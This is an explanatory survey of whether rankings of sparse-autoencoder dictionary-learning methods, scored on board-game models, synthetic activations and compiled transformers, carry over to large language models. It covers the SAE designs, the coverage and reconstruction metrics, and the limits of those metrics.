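# Do rankings of dictionary-learning methods on toy testbeds hold for large language models?

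## What is being ranked, and what it would mean for a ranking to transfer

Dictionary learning methods approximate a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Interpretability researchers use these methods to break down the internal states of language models. They have proposed many versions and want to know which works best. They can't score a dictionary directly on a language model, because nobody has a list of the directions it should contain. They therefore make some comparisons on smaller systems where such a list exists, but it is an open question whether the method that performs best there also performs best on a language model.

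### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses small models whose activation vectors have 512 entries.

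Reading such a vector one number at a time mostly fails. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*), so a high value on one of them is ambiguous.

A different unit comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Each feature (a property the model represents, such as past tense or positive sentiment) then has its own direction, and an activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly that feature is present.

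A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the model lets feature directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the problem with three colours in two dimensions. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart and red alone is present at strength 1, a reading along the red direction gives 1, and readings along green and blue give −1/2, which a network can remove by setting negative values to zero. If red and green are present together, both readings drop to 1/2. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear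 readout must recover each one.

This remains a hypothesis about language models, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses. Some interpretable features seem to have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. This matters because some testbeds are built so that the hypothesis holds.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

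If an activation vector is a sum of a few overlapping directions, the task is to find the directions from the sums alone. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that compresses nothing in the ordinary sense. It maps the activation vector *x* to a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds *x* from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

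$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies *x* by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. Each entry of *f(x)* is the activation of one latent. The second equation is the decoder. Each column of its matrix is one latent's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, weighted by their activations. Those columns are the dictionary, which can be very large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

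Training minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

where the first term measures the reconstruction error, *S* is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. The two aims pull against each other. For a given method and dictionary size, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, observe, one typically cannot get a sparser code without a worse reconstruction.

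This loss has no term for the model's features. Dictionary learning relies on the hope that if the model builds its activations from a few features at a time, the sparse code with the lowest loss will use those same features. A ranking of methods should measure whether it does, which can't be determined from the loss.

Five designs recur in the comparisons:

- The standard L1 SAE uses the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, and penalises the sum of the latents' activations (their L1 norm).
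- The Gated SAE computes separately which latents fire and how strongly, and penalises only the part that decides which ones fire.
- The TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest latents on each input and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty.
- The BatchTopK SAE, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the *n* × *k* largest activations across a batch of *n* inputs, so that one input can use more latents than another.
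- The JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes everything below it, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

The later four all avoid or limit a defect of the L1 penalty called shrinkage. The Gated SAE paper, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, illustrates it with one latent, a true value of 1 and λ = 1. The loss is (1 − *f*)² + *f*, which is lowest at *f* = 1/2, so the SAE outputs half the true value even though *f* = 1 would reconstruct it perfectly. BatchTopK also lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, because some inputs contain more than others. In Bussmann and colleagues' experiments, it used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others.

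Three more designs appear in the testbed studies. P-annealing changes the shape of the sparsity penalty during training. The Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of latents to each reconstruct the input. The Matching Pursuit SAE selects its latents one at a time.

### The numbers behind a ranking

Two of the common measures need no knowledge of the features. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures,

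$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

so that 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time. The two belong together, since an SAE with more active latents will usually reconstruct better. A fair comparison either fixes L0 or plots the whole curve.

The other measures treat a latent as a detector of some feature, and for these somebody has to know when the feature is present. Precision is the share of a latent's firings on which the feature really is there. Recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. Suppose a latent fires on 100 chess positions, 90 of which have a knight on f3, while 300 positions in the whole sample have one. Its precision is 0.9 and its recall 0.3. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,

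$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which here is 0.45, well under the ordinary average of 0.6. A latent cannot make up for missing most cases by being right about the few it catches.

Good reconstruction at low L0 does not guarantee good detectors. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input can reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate latent for every possible activation, but nobody would learn anything from such a dictionary.

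### Why a language model has no answer key

So a ranking by F1 is closer to what researchers want, but they mostly can't compute one for a language model because nobody has a full list of the model's features. They can instead label a few concepts they expect to find. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks and, for each one, looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. They concede that this relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. If no latent matches a label, the SAE may have missed the feature, or the model may never have had it.

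A testbed is a model or data source for which the answer key exists, at least in part. Researchers have built three main kinds.

Board-game models are small transformers (the type of network used in language models) trained on transcripts of chess or Othello games. The transcripts list only moves, but a simple linear classifier can recover the positions of the pieces from the model's activations. Facts such as "there is a knight on f3" can therefore serve as ground truth. Karvonen and colleagues place this setting between toy synthetic data and natural language because the network learned its own weights, but the researchers chose the list of facts.

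*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable code into transformer weights, so the programmer knows which variables the network computes. *InterpBench* (2024) provides semi-synthetic transformers for testing methods of finding features or circuits (the parts of a network that together carry out a computation).

Synthetic activations are generated without a network. The researcher draws a set of feature directions, uses a random process to choose which ones fire on each sample, and adds those together. Early versions had a handful of features, while *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) puts 16,384 into 768 dimensions. The researcher has the complete ground truth, including the strength of every feature on every sample.

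Each kind of testbed gives up some realism in order to have known correct answers. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in which predefined features limit how far the results generalise. Testbed builders tend to agree. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which showed superposition arising in tiny trained networks, said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

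### Three strengths of transfer

"The results transfer" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

Transfer in the weakest sense means that a phenomenon known from language models also appears in the testbed. For example, raising L0 in language models tends to raise the recall of latents and lower their precision, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see the same in their synthetic data. This agreement is a reason to think that the testbed shares some of the relevant structure, but it doesn't help in choosing a method, since every method may show the effect.

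A stronger claim is that the method that ranks first on the toy testbed also ranks first on the language model. Someone who wants to train one good SAE on a language model needs little more than this.

The strongest claim, ranking transfer proper, is that the methods keep their whole order. A researcher relies on something close to this when they use a testbed to drop the weaker half of the candidates before testing the rest on expensive models.

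It is tempting to treat the last two as more and less of the same thing, and to summarise both with a correlation. Spearman's rank correlation is the usual choice. For *n* methods, take the difference *d* between each method's two ranks and compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

which gives 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Here are four methods with their ranks on a testbed and two imaginary outcomes on a language model:

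| | Method A | Method B | Method C | Method D | Sum of *d*² | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testbed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | |
| Language model, outcome X | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Language model, outcome Y | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 0.2 |

The correlation between two rankings and whether they agree on the best method are separate measures, and neither can replace the other. Outcome X has the higher correlation, but a researcher who trusted the testbed would train method A when B was better. Under outcome Y, the same researcher would choose correctly even though the correlation is close to zero.

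Short rankings can also easily agree by chance. Four methods can be ranked in 24 ways. If their order on the language model were random, the winner would still match one time in four, and ρ would be at least 0.6 in 5 of the 24 cases, about 21%. Ranks also leave out the size of the gaps, so two methods that are practically tied can swap places without any substantive change.

There may also be no single order of methods on language models. Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU on two language models, measuring reconstruction error and how much the model's next-token predictions worsened when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK did better on both measures at every sparsity level they tried. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, it still reconstructed better at every level, but it worsened the predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest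 setting, 16 active latents. The result on the prediction measure thus depended on the language model. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the standard suite of language-model benchmarks for SAEs, likewise found that the order of seven designs depends on the measure and on L0. A claim of transfer therefore has to name the measure on each side, and it is hardly a fault in a testbed not to match an order that differs between language models.

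Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five findings from language models that recur on their testbed and conclude that performance on it transfers. Three of the five concern how particular designs compare, which is closer to a ranking than a shared phenomenon is. But the language-model findings were already known, so the agreement is some evidence of transfer, but weaker than a direct test would give. In a direct test, researchers would run the same set of methods on the testbed and on language models and compare the orders, ideally with the testbed's order fixed in advance.

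### Why researchers want the answer

Training and scoring SAEs takes much less compute on a toy testbed than on a large language model. Training one SAE on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. SAEBench allowed one to two hours per SAE for scoring alone. At the far end, the 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 needed 40 billion tokens of training data. Researchers have many design choices to try, with several random seeds for each, so a small group can test many more ideas on a toy testbed.

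Researchers already carry design choices from toy testbeds to language models. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, nearly all work on new SAE designs includes some experiment on synthetic data. They advise prototyping on the testbed and then validating promising designs on language-model benchmarks. They also defend a more modest use of the testbed as a lower bound, because a design that fails where the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. But none of the designs they tried recovered the features perfectly, so discarding the failures requires deciding how low a score is too low, which in practice means comparing designs with one another.

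Validation on language models also exposes only the designs that win on the testbed and then disappoint. Nobody runs this validation on designs that lose on the testbed, so if one of them would have done well on a language model, the literature doesn't record the mistake.

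## Board-game models: how they mark a dictionary and which methods won

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on a chess model and more than 500 on an Othello model, scored them against facts about the board, and used the scores to compare four ways of training an SAE.

### The two models

Both models are GPT-style transformers with 8 layers, 8 attention heads and 512-dimensional activation vectors. The Othello model, which comes from earlier work by Kenneth Li and others, was trained on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. Knowing the rules helps predict such moves, but knowing strategy does not. The chess model was trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, written as strings such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", which it reads one character at a time.

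Although both models were trained only on lists of moves, researchers believe that they track the board. The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and legality depends on where the pieces are. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) sampled 1,000 games from the Othello model, and 885 were legal from start to finish. Memorisation can't explain this, because the Othello game tree is far too large. Linear probes give more direct evidence. These simple classifiers recover the contents of the squares from the activations almost perfectly. Researchers have also changed the Othello model's next move by editing its internal board, which suggests that the model uses the information it holds.

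On the chess model, the probes succeed when the labels are "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, and fail when they are "white" and "black". A researcher who used only colour labels might have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board. To keep the labels consistent, Karvonen and colleagues took activations only from the token just before white's move.

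The chess model's internal board may be less consistent than the probe scores suggest, because the model learned from human games. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and others on an Othello model trained on real championship games. That model predicted a move after one opening but not after another, although both openings led to the same board. The Othello model in the testbed was trained on random games and didn't have this problem.

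Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) after the sixth layer, where probes had been accurate. Each SAE had 4,096 or 8,192 latents (8 or 16 times the number of dimensions) and was trained on 300 million tokens. Training took well under a day on one A100 graphics processor, and scoring took less than five minutes.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

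The answer key is a set of board state properties, which are yes-or-no facts such as whether a knight is on f3. Chess has 768 of these properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece (six per side) on each of the 64 squares. Othello has 128 because it has only two kinds of disc.

The chess key also has a set of strategy properties. Twelve are single facts, such as whether the player to move is in check, can castle, or has a fork. Another 64 record which squares the opponent threatens, and 64 more record which squares the player can legally move to. Karvonen and colleagues chose these properties from their knowledge of chess and from earlier interpretability work on AlphaZero, a chess-playing system. They made no such set for Othello because that model was trained on random moves, which strategy does not help predict.

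To score a latent as a detector, they first turn its activation into a yes or no. Latent *i* counts as "on" if its activation exceeds a fraction *t* of the largest value it reaches in the data. Call this detector φ. Coverage is then

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{t}\,\max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

where 𝒢 is the list of properties. In words, find the single best latent for each property, note its F1 score, and average over the list. The thresholds run from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the best one is usually 0.2 or lower. The printed formula takes the best threshold for each property separately. Cao and colleagues, who reused the scoring suite, describe one threshold for the whole list, which can only lower the score.

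Suppose a latent fires on 40 positions, and 38 of them are among the 100 positions in the sample with a knight on f3. Its precision is 38/40 = 0.95 and its recall is 38/100 = 0.38, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.95 \times 0.38}{0.95 + 0.38} \approx 0.54$$

If no other latent does better on this property, the knight contributes 0.54 to the average, however many other latents catch the positions that this one missed. (An SAE that spreads a property over several latents loses coverage for the same reason.)

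Board reconstruction pools the latents. On 1,000 training games, Karvonen and colleagues find every latent that detects some property with a precision of at least 0.95. They then predict the board in 1,000 other games with a simple rule: a property holds if any of its high-precision latents is on. The latent in the example just passes the bar. Whenever it fires, the rule puts a knight on f3, and other precise latents can supply some of the 62 positions that it missed. The score compares the predicted board *b̂* with the true board *b*, position by position:

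$$\text{Rec} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}} \max_{t}\, F_1\big(\hat{b}_t(x);\, b(x)\big)$$

Empty squares earn nothing, so an SAE with no precise latents scores zero.

The rule assumes that interpretable latents tend to be precise even if they miss many cases. For example, a latent that fires only when there is a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3 detects each piece precisely but misses positions with only one of them. Such latents are common in the chess SAEs, which is why reconstruction scores for piece placement are much higher than coverage scores. Reconstruction is the lower score for "the player to move can give check". The best latent has an F1 score of 0.54, but few latents meet the precision threshold, and reconstruction is only 0.27. Karvonen and colleagues warn that another rule for rebuilding the board could give qualitatively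 different results.

### What the scores measure, and what inflates them

The best SAE of any kind reached these scores on piece placement:

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

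The top row is a control, an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing. Such an SAE can still find patterns in the input, but its score here is low, so the scores in the middle row mostly reflect what the model learned. The bottom row shows how much information someone who already has the labels can get from the activations, which is more than even the best SAE captures.

The table makes the size of that gap look more certain than it is. In the same paper's breakdown by concept, the best chess SAE scores 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction on piece placement. These scores differ from the table's, presumably because the breakdown pools them differently. For Othello, Cao and colleagues found that the scoring suite divides by 192 properties (three possible contents for each of 64 squares) after masking the 64 that concern blank squares, which caps coverage at 128/192, or 0.667.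 If the published 0.52 has the same cap, the average over the 128 properties that count is 0.78. The correction multiplies every SAE's score by the same factor, so it narrows the gap to the probes without changing the methods' ranking.

The testbed also had to exclude answers that can be read from the transcript alone. Early in a chess game most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a detector of the move number can look like a detector of the board. Karvonen and colleagues showed the size of this effect with an SAE trained after the first layer, where probes find very little board information. It scored 0.52 on reconstruction when pieces on their starting squares counted and 0.01 when they didn't. The main results leave those pieces out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) found no equivalent control in the language-model benchmarks they reviewed for their survey, *Feature Superposition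 in Neural Networks*.

This masking doesn't protect the strategy set. On "the player to move still has a queen", the best SAE on the random network scores 0.95 for reconstruction and 0.93 for coverage, against 0.97 and 0.96 on the trained one, so a property like this can hardly separate a good dictionary from a bad one. On forks and pins, even the probes score only 0.68 and 0.67. The model may not represent these concepts linearly, so an SAE's failure to find them may not be a flaw. The piece-placement scores are the better basis for a ranking.

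### p-annealing and the order of the four methods

The comparison covered two architectures, the standard SAE and the Gated SAE, each trained with and without a new technique called p-annealing. The technique changes the sparsity penalty to

$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i(x)^{p_s}$$

where *s* is the training step. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary L1 penalty. As *p* approaches 0, each active latent costs nearly the same whatever its activation, so the penalty comes close to counting the active latents, which is what researchers wanted to limit in the first place.

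At *p* = 1, two latents with activations 4 and 0.1 add 4 and 0.1 to the penalty, a ratio of 40 to 1, so the SAE reduces the penalty most by shrinking the strong one. At *p* = 0.2, they add about 1.32 and 0.63, a ratio of roughly 2 to 1. Shrinking the strong latent then reduces the penalty only a little, while switching off the weak one reduces it nearly half as much as switching off the strong one. Lowering *p* therefore makes the penalty favor fewer activations over smaller ones.

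Training with a low *p* from the start tends to get stuck in poor solutions, as Karvonen and colleagues saw in early experiments. They therefore keep *p* at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then lower it in a straight line to 0.2 by the end of training. Changing *p* also changes the overall size of the penalty, so they rescale the coefficient at every step:

$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s \, \frac{\sum f_i^{\,p_s}}{\sum f_i^{\,p_{s+1}}}$$

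The sums cover the latents' activations on the most recent batches. If lowering *p* would double the penalty on those batches, the coefficient halves, so the pressure towards sparsity stays about the same. With a fixed coefficient, the penalty was far too weak early in training, and the results were worse than without annealing.

Standard SAEs trained with p-annealing consistently beat those trained with a constant L1 penalty, both on coverage and on the older measures. On coverage, the p-annealed SAEs did about as well as Gated SAEs, which also ranked above the constant-penalty SAEs.

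The only firm result in this ranking is that p-annealing and Gated SAEs beat the plain L1 penalty. The ranking comes mostly from scatterplots of many SAEs with different settings, and the table of best scores doesn't separate the methods. Karvonen and colleagues call the coverage of p-annealing and Gated SAEs comparable, but a few lines later they write that p-annealing resembles Gated SAEs on the older measures and shows "clear improvements" on the new ones.

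The board-game study compared every method at the same two dictionary sizes. P-annealing might beat Gated SAEs, rather than tie with them, if the methods were given equal training compute. Karvonen and colleagues count Gated SAEs as needing 50% more compute per forward pass. In the conference version of the Gated SAE paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues attribute the extra compute to training, where the loss requires a second run of the decoder. Once trained, a Gated SAE takes little more compute to run than a standard one, because the two halves of its encoder share most of their weights. In their own tests, they gave the standard SAEs a 50% larger dictionary to make up for the difference in training compute.

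Both methods reduce shrinkage, and there was more of it to reduce in the Othello SAEs than in the chess SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues measured shrinkage with a ratio γ, which is 1 when reconstructions have the right size and lower when they are too small. It was around 0.80 for the Othello SAEs and 0.98 for the chess SAEs. If a method wins mainly because it prevents shrinkage, its margin should depend on the model under study, even between two networks with the same architecture.

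### Where coverage disagreed with the older measures

Before the board-game scores, researchers mostly judged an SAE by L0 and loss recovered. To get loss recovered, they replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how well it still predicts the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here *H*<sub>SAE</sub> is the prediction loss with the reconstruction in place, *H*<sub>0</sub> is the loss with the activation set to zero, and *H*<sub>orig</sub> is the loss with the original activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than zeros scores 0.

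The new scores were broadly consistent with the old ones on sparsity. Coverage and reconstruction both peaked near the bend in the curve of loss recovered against L0, where activating more latents adds little to the loss recovered. The researchers also found the latents easiest to interpret by hand there.

The measures ranked the methods differently, though. In the chess results, Gated SAEs did better than p-annealed SAEs on the older measure, loss recovered, but the two scored about the same on coverage.

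SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on L0 and loss recovered, but the larger ones did better on coverage and board reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues had expected the larger SAEs to be better because they have more capacity, so they count this result in favour of their coverage and reconstruction scores.

That argument is weaker than it looks because both scores favor larger dictionaries. Coverage takes the best latent for each property, and doubling the number of latents doubles the number of candidates. For reconstruction, a larger dictionary has more latents that might pass the precision threshold. Some of the advantage could be real, and some could come from how the scores work. Comparing the same two sizes on the random network could separate the two, since that network has no learned board representation for extra latents to find.

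Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their scores. The scores apply only to chess and Othello, and building an equally objective measure for natural language "remains a significant challenge". The researchers chose the properties, so the list may omit concepts that the model uses, and an SAE gets no credit for finding those. The scores also don't measure whether a dictionary is useful for later interpretability work, such as explaining or changing a model's decision.

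### Later comparisons on game models

Researchers soon adopted the scores, often for purposes other than ranking SAE designs. *Playing Dumb* (2026) used a variant to choose among JumpReLU SAEs for Maia-2, another chess transformer, on the grounds that reconstruction loss alone doesn't show whether a dictionary has captured the structure of chess. It scored dictionaries from 1 to 16 times the width of the layer's output on 93 labelled chess concepts and chose the largest, with 16,384 latents. This fits the earlier result on dictionary size but is open to the same doubt, because the score again rewards the best latent for each concept.

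In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used the two scores to rank whole networks. They wanted a language model whose own neurons are interpretable without an SAE. In an ordinary GPT-2-style chess model, the 4,096 neurons in the tested layer scored 0.356 for coverage and 0.608 for reconstruction. In a separate test of width, a model with 8,192 neurons in that layer scored 0.53 for coverage, compared with 0.45 for an SAE with 4,096 latents on a model with 2,048 neurons there. A wide enough network can therefore score higher than an SAE on coverage.

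Unlike most testbed work, the study also compares methods on both chess and English text. Its final design splits the layer into several "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. On chess, it beat an SAE with the same total number of parameters. On English, the small version only matched GPT-2 with an SAE, and the medium version did better. The direction of the result carried over, but the language test used a different measure (how well another model could predict from a short description whether a neuron fires). The study also compared network architectures with an SAE, so it leaves open whether a ranking of SAE designs would carry over.

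*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contains the most relevant check on the 2024 ranking, in an appendix. It compares its new design, the Matryoshka SAE, with ReLU, p-annealed, Gated and TopK SAEs on the chess model, using the same two scores. It reports no significant difference between the Matryoshka SAE and the others up to an L0 of about 150. Each design tended to peak in that range, and the peaks were fairly close together. At higher L0, the Matryoshka SAE did slightly worse.

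The gaps between methods are smaller in these results, but the earlier order isn't reversed. The two studies may be compatible. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs across the whole range of sparsity, and a method can be better at most settings even if its best SAE is hardly better than the best from other methods. If so, a researcher who plans to tune each design and keep the best SAE would learn little from the 2024 ranking.

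The Matryoshka paper gives more weight to its results from Gemma-2-2B, a much larger language model. It points out that an L0 of 150 or more is a large share of the chess model's 512 dimensions (150 is already 29%), whereas even the highest L0 on Gemma was a much smaller share. This is a reasonable explanation for the decline at high L0, but it doesn't explain the near tie between the designs at low L0. This preference was also formed with both sets of results available, and the chess results gave the Matryoshka design no advantage.

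Cao and colleagues ran the widest comparison so far, testing eight designs on the Othello model. These were the original four plus TopK, BatchTopK and two designs based on distances or angles to learned prototypes (SpaDE and CosineSpaDE). They read the same place in the network as Karvonen and colleagues, but call it layer 5 because they count from zero.

Differences in sparsity were the main obstacle to a fair test. With default settings, the eight designs had between 32 and 1,808 active latents (L0). Cao and colleagues therefore found the best-scoring SAE of each design, averaged their L0 values to get a target of about 219, and then took the SAE of each design closest to that target. The final eight had L0 values between 184 and 260. Even so, their reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, a much larger spread than the near tie on chess. Matching sparsity can also put some designs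 at a disadvantage, because a design that works best at an L0 of 60 is tested near 200.

To detect illegal moves, they measured how much the activations change from one turn to the next, since an unusually small change tends to accompany an illegal move. On the raw activations, this separated illegal from legal moves with an AUROC of 0.68, meaning that a random illegal move looks more suspicious than a random legal one 68% of the time. On SAE latents, the result depended on the SAE's design, and the Gated SAE did best, at about 0.75.

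Gated's first place is consistent with the 2024 ranking, in which it shared first place. But it doesn't independently confirm that ranking, because Cao and colleagues took five of the eight SAEs, including the Gated one, from the set that Karvonen and colleagues had released. They trained the other three themselves on rescaled activations, while the released five were trained on raw ones. Each design was also represented by a single SAE, so a high rank could reflect a lucky training run rather than a better method.

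## Compiled transformers: what hand-set weights give and what trained weights lack

Researchers wrote the list of facts for the board-game models, but the weights came from training. In a compiled transformer, the weights come from a program instead, so the programmer knows every variable in the network and the direction that represents it. Nobody seems to have used this knowledge to rank SAE designs.

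### From a three-line program to weights

The programs are written in RASP, a small language introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021). RASP was designed to have the same limits on information flow as a transformer. Each variable holds one value for each position in the input. A program can apply a function at each position separately, as a transformer's MLP layers do. It can also collect values from other positions, as attention does.

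The main example in *Tracr* computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with a 1. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages `is_x` over the selection. On the input "xacx" the variables take these values:

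| Position | Letter | `is_x` | `frac_prevs` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1/2 |

The compiler works out which values each variable can take, then builds the network from a library of hand-made parts. `is_x` becomes an MLP layer that looks up the letter and writes a 1 if it is "x". The other two lines become one attention head, whose weights spread attention almost equally over the selected positions and give the others almost none. At position 3, the head puts about a third of its attention on each of "x", "a" and "c", so it writes 1/3.

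All of these values sit in the residual stream. Tracr gives each variable its own subspace, at right angles to all the others, and reserves it for that variable through the whole network. A numerical variable such as `frac_prevs` takes one direction, and its value is the distance along it. A categorical variable, such as the current letter, takes one direction for each possible value. The compiled model has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input and the last two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. At position 4 of "xacx", the final activation vector is

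$$h = e_{\text{letter x}} + e_{\text{position 4}} + e_{\text{constant}} + e_{\text{is\_x}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,e_{\text{frac\_prevs}}$$

where each *e* is a vector of length 1 along one axis, and the constant is a dimension that always holds a 1.

For any input to a compiled transformer, the programmer has a complete answer key that lists which directions are present, how strong each one is, which layer wrote it and which later layer reads it. The answer key for a board-game model lists only facts about the board position.

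### An easy target with an awkward answer key

This target is too easy in one respect, because the feature directions are the coordinate axes and anyone could read off the variables one number at a time without a dictionary. *InterpBench* points out that most of the weights and activations in such a model are zero, and that no features are in superposition. The model also has no training noise and no features beyond those the programmer listed. *TracrBench* (2024), a collection of 121 compiled transformers, warns against developing methods on its models because there are too few of them and their weights are so unlike trained ones. The Tracr researchers regard a test on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

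The small number of possible activations also lets an SAE memorize them. Just after the MLP layer writes `is_x`, the vector depends only on the letter and its position. Four letters in four positions give 16 vectors, or 17 with the marker that opens every input. An SAE with 17 latents could store each vector in its own latent and reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent. Gao and colleagues described this useless solution for an infinitely wide SAE, but here a very small one can reach it.

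A good method could also fail to clear the minimum bar. After that same MLP layer, `is_x` equals 1 exactly when the letter direction for "x" does. An SAE can reconstruct the pair perfectly with two latents, each with an activation of 1, or with a single latent halfway between the two directions and an activation of √2, about 1.41. The single latent is better on L0 (1 against 2) and on the L1 penalty (1.41 against 2), so training should favour it, but its cosine similarity with each true direction is only 0.71. No method that uses only these activations could separate the two directions, because they never occur apart. A low score on a compiled model could therefore mean that the method is bad, or that the programmer's variables are not the sparsest description of the activations.

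### What compression restores

Tracr includes a step that makes the variables share space. It adds a matrix *W* with one row for each of the *D* original dimensions and *d* columns, where *d* is smaller than *D*. Each layer's output passes through *W* on its way into the residual stream and through the transpose of *W* on its way out. Training changes *W* alone and leaves the compiled weights frozen. The loss is

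$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \sum_{i} \lVert h_i(x) - \hat{h}_i(x) \rVert^2$$

where the first term penalises wrong answers and the second penalises any layer *i* whose output differs from that of the original model.

The `frac_prevs` model can shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of accuracy. At 8 dimensions, the letter "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly keep separate dimensions. The directions for the other letters disappear because the program never has to distinguish "a" from "b". The position directions overlap, which fits the idea that features share dimensions with the least interference when they don't occur together. Compression therefore restores superposition. Each row of *W* gives a variable's new direction.

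However, the compiler's annotations remain reliable only if the compressed network still runs the same program. On a program that sorts numbers, the compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The compiled model had stored each number's target position as a category, with one direction per position, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number along one direction. Training had changed only the compression weights, yet the researchers concede that "the compiler's annotations no longer serve as the exact ground truth".

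*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) applied the same idea to programs that reverse and sort short sequences, with five possible symbols and at most five positions. It used SAEs to measure how much superposition the compression produced, and did not compare SAE designs.

### InterpBench: trained weights, known circuit

InterpBench aims for realism by training transformers from scratch while forcing them to follow known circuits. Of its 86 models, 85 follow circuits from Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2.

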